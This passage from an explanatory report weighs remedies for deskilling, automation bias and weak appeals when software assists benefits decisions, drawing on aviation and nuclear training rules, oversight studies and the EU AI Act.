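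The samples are fairly small. A specimen report from the US Department of Labor, with invented results for a "State ZZ", lists about 130 re-checked cases for each of three types of denial. For one type, 11.55% of denials are wrong, with a margin of about six points either way. If the benefits office re-checked 130 of its unappealed refusals and found 5% wrong, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Appeals might then have corrected anywhere from half to 88% of the errors. Re-checking 1,000 refusals would narrow the share corrected to between 58% and 71%.

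Food assistance has a similar audit, but its published figure is harder to use. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* table for fiscal year 2024 gives each state a "case and procedural error rate", which was 18.4% in Idaho and 82.3% in Georgia. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* lists a state goal of 1% or better. The rate counts procedural mistakes as well as wrong decisions, so Georgia did not necessarily refuse food aid wrongly in four cases out of five. A claimant needs a wrong decision reversed, but a defective notice may stop her from finding out that it was wrong. Auditors would show much more about contestability if they published the two rates separately.

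The 64% also does not reflect how long people waited. If 300 of the 800 successful claimants got their money only after they had fallen behind with the rent, appeals corrected 500 of the 1,250 errors in time, or 40%. The office should measure the delay from the original refusal to the payment, and include appeals that are still open. If it left those out, a backlog of old cases would make it look faster than it is.

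To check whether notices work, the office could telephone a random sample of refused claimants soon after the letters go out, since proof of posting doesn't show whether a claimant received or understood the letter. It could ask each claimant whether the letter arrived, why she thinks her claim was refused, whether she knows that software assessed it, and whether she knows how to appeal.

Finally, the office should compare the claimants who win appeals with those whose wrongful refusals come to light only in the re-check. Suppose 250 of the 1,250 wrongly refused claimants had an adviser, and 225 of them got the decision reversed. That leaves 575 successes among the 1,000 without an adviser, so the correction rate was 90% with an adviser and 57.5% without one. Claimants with advisers may also differ in other ways, such as being better at paperwork. But the office would know that its appeals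 process corrects most wrongful refusals when claimants have an adviser and misses more than two in five when they don't, which the overall success rate of 80% does not show.

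## Do the remedies for one failure help with the others?

A benefits office can make its officers practise if they have lost skill, and can change what they see on the screen if they sign decisions without checking them, but neither change gives a claimant a better appeal. Some remedies help with more than one failure, while others fix one and make another worse.

### Making people practise

US rules require nuclear reactor operators to keep practicing. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under a colleague's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties. Operators also take an operating test every year.

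The rules also list tasks that operators must carry out, because an operator could spend all 56 hours watching a plant run smoothly, which would not preserve emergency skills. Yearly tasks include shutting down the plant and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power, and tasks required every two years include dealing with a faulty automatic control system. Operators can do much of this on a simulator, and the regulator can approve a different programme based on a systematic approach to training.

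Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days, and those made in a simulator count. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, which contains this rule, doesn't require pilots to fly them by hand, but the eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, which covers captains at smaller commercial operators, counts only those made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Even hand-flown landings mostly exercise handling skills, which the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's simulator study had kept. They give less practice in navigation and diagnosis, which those pilots found harder. Airlines must also train and test their pilots, so the 90-day rule is not the only safeguard.

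Encouraging practice achieves little if nobody checks whether it happens. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which estimates that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots did so and had not established whether its advice had made any difference. PBS reports that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions.

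The audit also suggests why flying practice doesn't cure complacency. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring, beyond listening to what pilots called out to each other. A pilot can be excellent at flying by hand and still fail to notice that the autopilot has the wrong setting. The auditors mention a better test, which is to measure whether pilots detect changes to the autopilot's settings or deviations from the flight path.

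The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) offers recommended practices. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, where feasible, in ordinary flights. Neither document sets a minimum amount of manual flying. EASA reports that some European airlines require full automation except for takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible. EASA is also more cautious than the FAA about extensive manual flying with passengers on board. Automation generally leaves the crew more attention for monitoring, so practising manual flying in flight can interfere with monitoring.

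Officers at the benefits office could practise more safely by deciding a random 5% of claims from the papers alone. Suppose an officer handles 40 files a day at six minutes each, and deciding a claim without the software takes 30 minutes. Two such claims a day would add 48 minutes, or 20%, to the time spent on files. But the office could then compare the officer's decisions with the software's recommendations, which would reveal errors that nobody had been looking for. This would help the office judge how much checking the software needs, even if practice didn't make officers check the other 38 files more carefully. It wouldn't directly help claimants, but it would help ensure that somebody could judge an appeal.

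Staff can practise without doing all the old work by hand. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They warn that counting course hours doesn't show whether anyone has learned anything. They also suggest that an office that has already lost skill could accept more false alarms as a stopgap. In their model, staff with the best checker detect only 21.5% of errors when it first fails, but they would detect 50.6% if they accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%. The office would have to re-examine many more correct decisions, which might be tolerable for a week but not for a year.

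### Deciding before seeing the answer

Requiring officers to record a decision before they see the software's gives them practice and makes them look at the file. The best-known test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), an experiment in which 199 people made choices about food with an AI's help. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion and some had to ask for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown each suggestion and an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and an office can't assume that all its staff do.

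Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first does more harm than good if the AI is usually better than the radiologist.

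The radiologists did not take longer when they had to decide first, probably because they would have examined the X-ray anyway. But a benefits officer whose software summarises a 60-page file would have to read the file itself. The time added by deciding first therefore depends on how much work the software was saving, and it will be greatest in offices that bought software to save time.

Committing to an answer first doesn't prevent people from abandoning it. In one study, 46 physicians answered clinical questions before seeing a language model's answers. When the model gave a wrong answer with a supporting citation, they usually switched to it. The study did not compare them with physicians who saw the model's answer first, so they might have deferred even more without committing beforehand.

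The evidence that deciding first protects skill is weaker. The writing experiment *Borrowed or kept* found a benefit, but only in a test 20 minutes later. According to the VietNamNet news article *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, clinical trials have not yet shown that any strategy prevents deskilling among doctors, and a decide-first rule may be hard to implement as AI becomes easier to reach. For example, a trainee could consult a chatbot on her phone before typing the answer she is supposed to reach alone.

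A record of the first decision could also help the claimant. If it shows that the officer was going to grant the claim and changed his mind only after seeing the software's recommendation, she has a good reason to ask for a review. She benefits only if the office shows her the record, and officers who know that claimants can see it may start writing vaguer first decisions.

### Questions that interrupt

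A lighter form of friction leaves the software's answer on the screen but makes the officer think before accepting it. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two designs. A "Reflection Machine" prompts the officer to consider why the system might have made its recommendation, what else could explain the evidence and which facts the system may have overlooked. A "defeater" is a built-in challenge to the recommendation. It can warn that the data may be unreliable, for example because the software read a form from a poor scan, or present evidence for a different conclusion, such as a specialist's letter that mentions a wheelchair.

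Jovchevski and colleagues prefer defeaters that present contrary evidence, because these directly contest the recommendation. But a warning about the scan would be at least as useful for the claimant whose 20 metres became 200, because the officer would know exactly what to check and could settle the matter by opening one page.

Reflection takes time, so neither design suits a decision that someone has to make within seconds. Even when there is time, people may learn to click through the questions. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that the system vary its follow-up questions and respond to the substance of what the user writes. Their concern is reasonable, because the software testers in Anthropic's experiment were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after dozens of permission requests.

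Users might also defer to the tool meant to stop them deferring. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that users have less to defer to because a Reflection Machine gives them questions instead of facts. This answer is fair for questions but weaker for defeaters, which do supply facts. An officer used to seeing a warning on bad scans may also take the absence of a warning to mean that the scan is good, and so make an omission error because of the safeguard. More warnings would not necessarily help, because too many can overload officers or lead them to ignore all of them.

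The paper is conceptual and includes no trial of either design. The 2026 trial in which warning signals raised physicians' scores offers some indirect evidence, though the physicians may simply have deferred to the signals. Explanations are not a reliable substitute. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not consistently reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions and sometimes increased it.

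Where the friction appears may matter as much as its form. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. These are participants' impressions, not counts of errors caught, but they fit the earlier calculation, in which checking a handwritten form was worth far more than checking a typed one. The benefits office should therefore interrupt officers mainly over handwritten forms.

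Neither design gives a claimant a way to appeal. But if the office recorded the warning about the scan and printed it on the refusal letter, she would have a reason to challenge the decision and a good idea of what went wrong.

### What a human signature guarantees

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of automation by requiring a person to oversee it. Under the EU AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*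 (2026) notes that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028.

These provisions address complacency more than the other two failures, but only partly. Knowing about automation bias does not prevent it. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had spent 20 hours learning to use language models critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The benefits office's supplier could warn officers clearly about over-reliance, but managers could still give them too little time to act on the warning.

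Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently missed 20% of false matches, only 4% would get past both. In practice, both look at the same pair of faces and know that the system reported a match, so they will probably share some mistakes. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking too. National or EU law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match can do great harm in those areas.

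The Act contains even less about maintaining skill. Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without AI. An officer could meet the standard when appointed and fall below it three years later. The two articles require nothing like the reactor operators' quarterly shifts or annual test.

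The 2026 amendments also weakened a broader duty on staff knowledge. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they need only take measures to support its development. The European Parliament and Council say the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. AI literacy would not replace lost expertise, because an officer can know a great deal about language models and still have forgotten how to interpret a neurological report.

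### Can oversight do more harm than good?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they rely on overseers to do what people mostly can't. As a result, the policies legitimise flawed systems without fixing them. They also let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility, since there is always an overseer to blame.

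This could leave people worse off. Suppose the benefits office would let software decide claims alone only if it got no more than 1% wrong. A supplier offers a program that gets 3% wrong, and the managers accept it because they expect officers to catch 80% of the errors, leaving 0.6% of decisions wrong. If the officers catch only 20%, 2.4% of decisions remain wrong. The office would have made fewer than half as many errors if it had insisted on software that met the 1% limit without relying on officers to correct it.

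Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. Australia's experience with Robodebt supports this approach. Adding a manual step did not make the debts lawful, because the method itself was wrong. Better training for officers following the same method would not have changed that, but a serious review of the method before the scheme began might have.

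Gaube and colleagues cite Green and accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. Their framework suggests a good reply to him, though they did not write it as one. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature alone is not enough. They also divide the work among several layers. One person may correct individual outputs, developers may look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers may enforce legal duties. An officer with six minutes might miss one misread form, but an analyst who sees that surprisingly many people with handwritten forms are recorded as able to walk 200 metres could find the fault without reading any file under pressure.

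This answers the claim that human oversight can't work, but it doesn't justify a policy that only requires someone to be present. Green's evidence is strongest against oversight by an individual checking one output at a time. The broader oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe depends on institutions that study errors and can change or withdraw the system, which is close to what Green wants. Both positions imply that the benefits office should measure which errors its officers catch before counting them as a safeguard.

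### Where the remedies conflict

If people check so badly, the office could let the software decide every claim and give claimants a generous right of appeal. No officer could then be complacent, although managers could still neglect the software. A claimant might even gain legally, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. An officer's merely nominal signature should not take a refusal outside Article 22, but she would have trouble proving that the officer never looked at her form. She would not have to prove this if the office openly left the decision to software, so she could be better protected without the officer. A right of appeal that applies however the organisation made the decision, like the one in Medicare Advantage, avoids this problem.

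However, full automation would speed up the loss of skill. The officers who used to decide claims would leave or move to other work, and a few reviewers would handle the appeals. These reviewers might stay very good at judging disputed refusals, but they would see few ordinary claims and almost no wrong grants, since people who receive money by mistake rarely appeal. When the reviewers retired, the office would have no experienced officers to replace them, and the strong appeals process that justified removing people would depend on a skill the office no longer taught.

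The plan also relies on people appealing, and few Medicare Advantage patients do. An office that automates fully would need to re-check a random sample of its decisions, including approvals. Reviewers who worked from the original papers would also get practice on ordinary claims, which would solve part of the skill problem.

Written reasons involve less conflict, because they can help both the officer and the claimant. Suppose the officer has to name the fact that decided the claim and the page where he found it. To write that the claimant can walk 200 metres, he must open her form, where he will see "20". If he misreads it too, she can see his reading in the letter and point out the mistake. Finding and weighing the evidence also gives him some of the practice he would lose by pressing a button.

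If officers have to give reasons only when they reject the software's recommendation, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that such a rule discourages people from questioning the system. Officers should therefore also justify accepting a recommendation, at least for refusals and a random sample of grants. They must also write the reasons themselves. If a language model drafts them from the software's output, an officer can sign a fluent explanation without reading the claimant's form, and she will wrongly believe that someone read it.

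It also matters what the office holds officers accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a different part of the task. If an office asks for written reasons but rewards officers only for speed, they will probably write very short ones.

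Deskilling and complacency can weaken appeals. If the officers who make first decisions also review appeals, the reviewer may have lost the same skills as the original officer and be used to accepting the same recommendations. A different officer is better than the original one, who may want to defend his decision, but that alone is not enough. Reviewers should regularly decide claims without the software, and on appeal they should read the claimant's evidence before seeing the software's recommendation. Deciding before seeing it makes more sense for appeals than for routine work, because there are fewer cases and somebody has already disputed the answer.

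Sending appeals to another AI system would be faster, and speed matters to someone living without the money. But the second system may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 100 wrongly refused claimants appeal, and the second system would repeat the mistake in 60 of their cases. It can correct at most 40, however accurate it is on claims in general. An office could limit the damage by letting the second system grant appeals but not reject them, and sending the rest to a skilled person. Up to 40 claimants would get their money quickly, and the person could still correct the other refusals. The office would also have to check a sample of the granted appeals, because nobody else would report the ones granted wrongly.

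| Remedy | Deskilling | Complacency and automation bias | Loss of contestability | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required practice and regular tests | Helps directly if people practise the skills that fade | Little direct help, though unaided decisions can reveal the system's errors | Keeps people who can judge an appeal | Time, and practice that nobody measures |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Probably helps, but the evidence is thin | Reduces acceptance of wrong advice, and sometimes of right advice | Helps if the affected person can see the first decision | Time, and users dislike it |
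| Reflection prompts and defeaters | Unknown | May help, especially on risky cases | Helps only if the organisation discloses the doubts raised | Habit, overload and deference to the prompts |
| Human sign-off | Preserves some practice if the person really checks | Helps only with enough skill, time and authority | Can weaken it by hiding that software in effect made the decision alone | False reassurance about a flawed system |
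| Written reasons that cite the evidence | Gives some practice | Makes it harder to skip the file | Gives the affected person grounds for a challenge | Time, and reasons that software writes |
| Full automation with strong appeals | Makes it worse | Removes the operator, but managers can still neglect the system | Helps those who appeal, while skilled reviewers last | Errors that nobody appeals |
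| Independent review by skilled people | Preserves skill among the reviewers | Exposes missed errors if the organisation acts on the results | Helps directly | Expense and delay |
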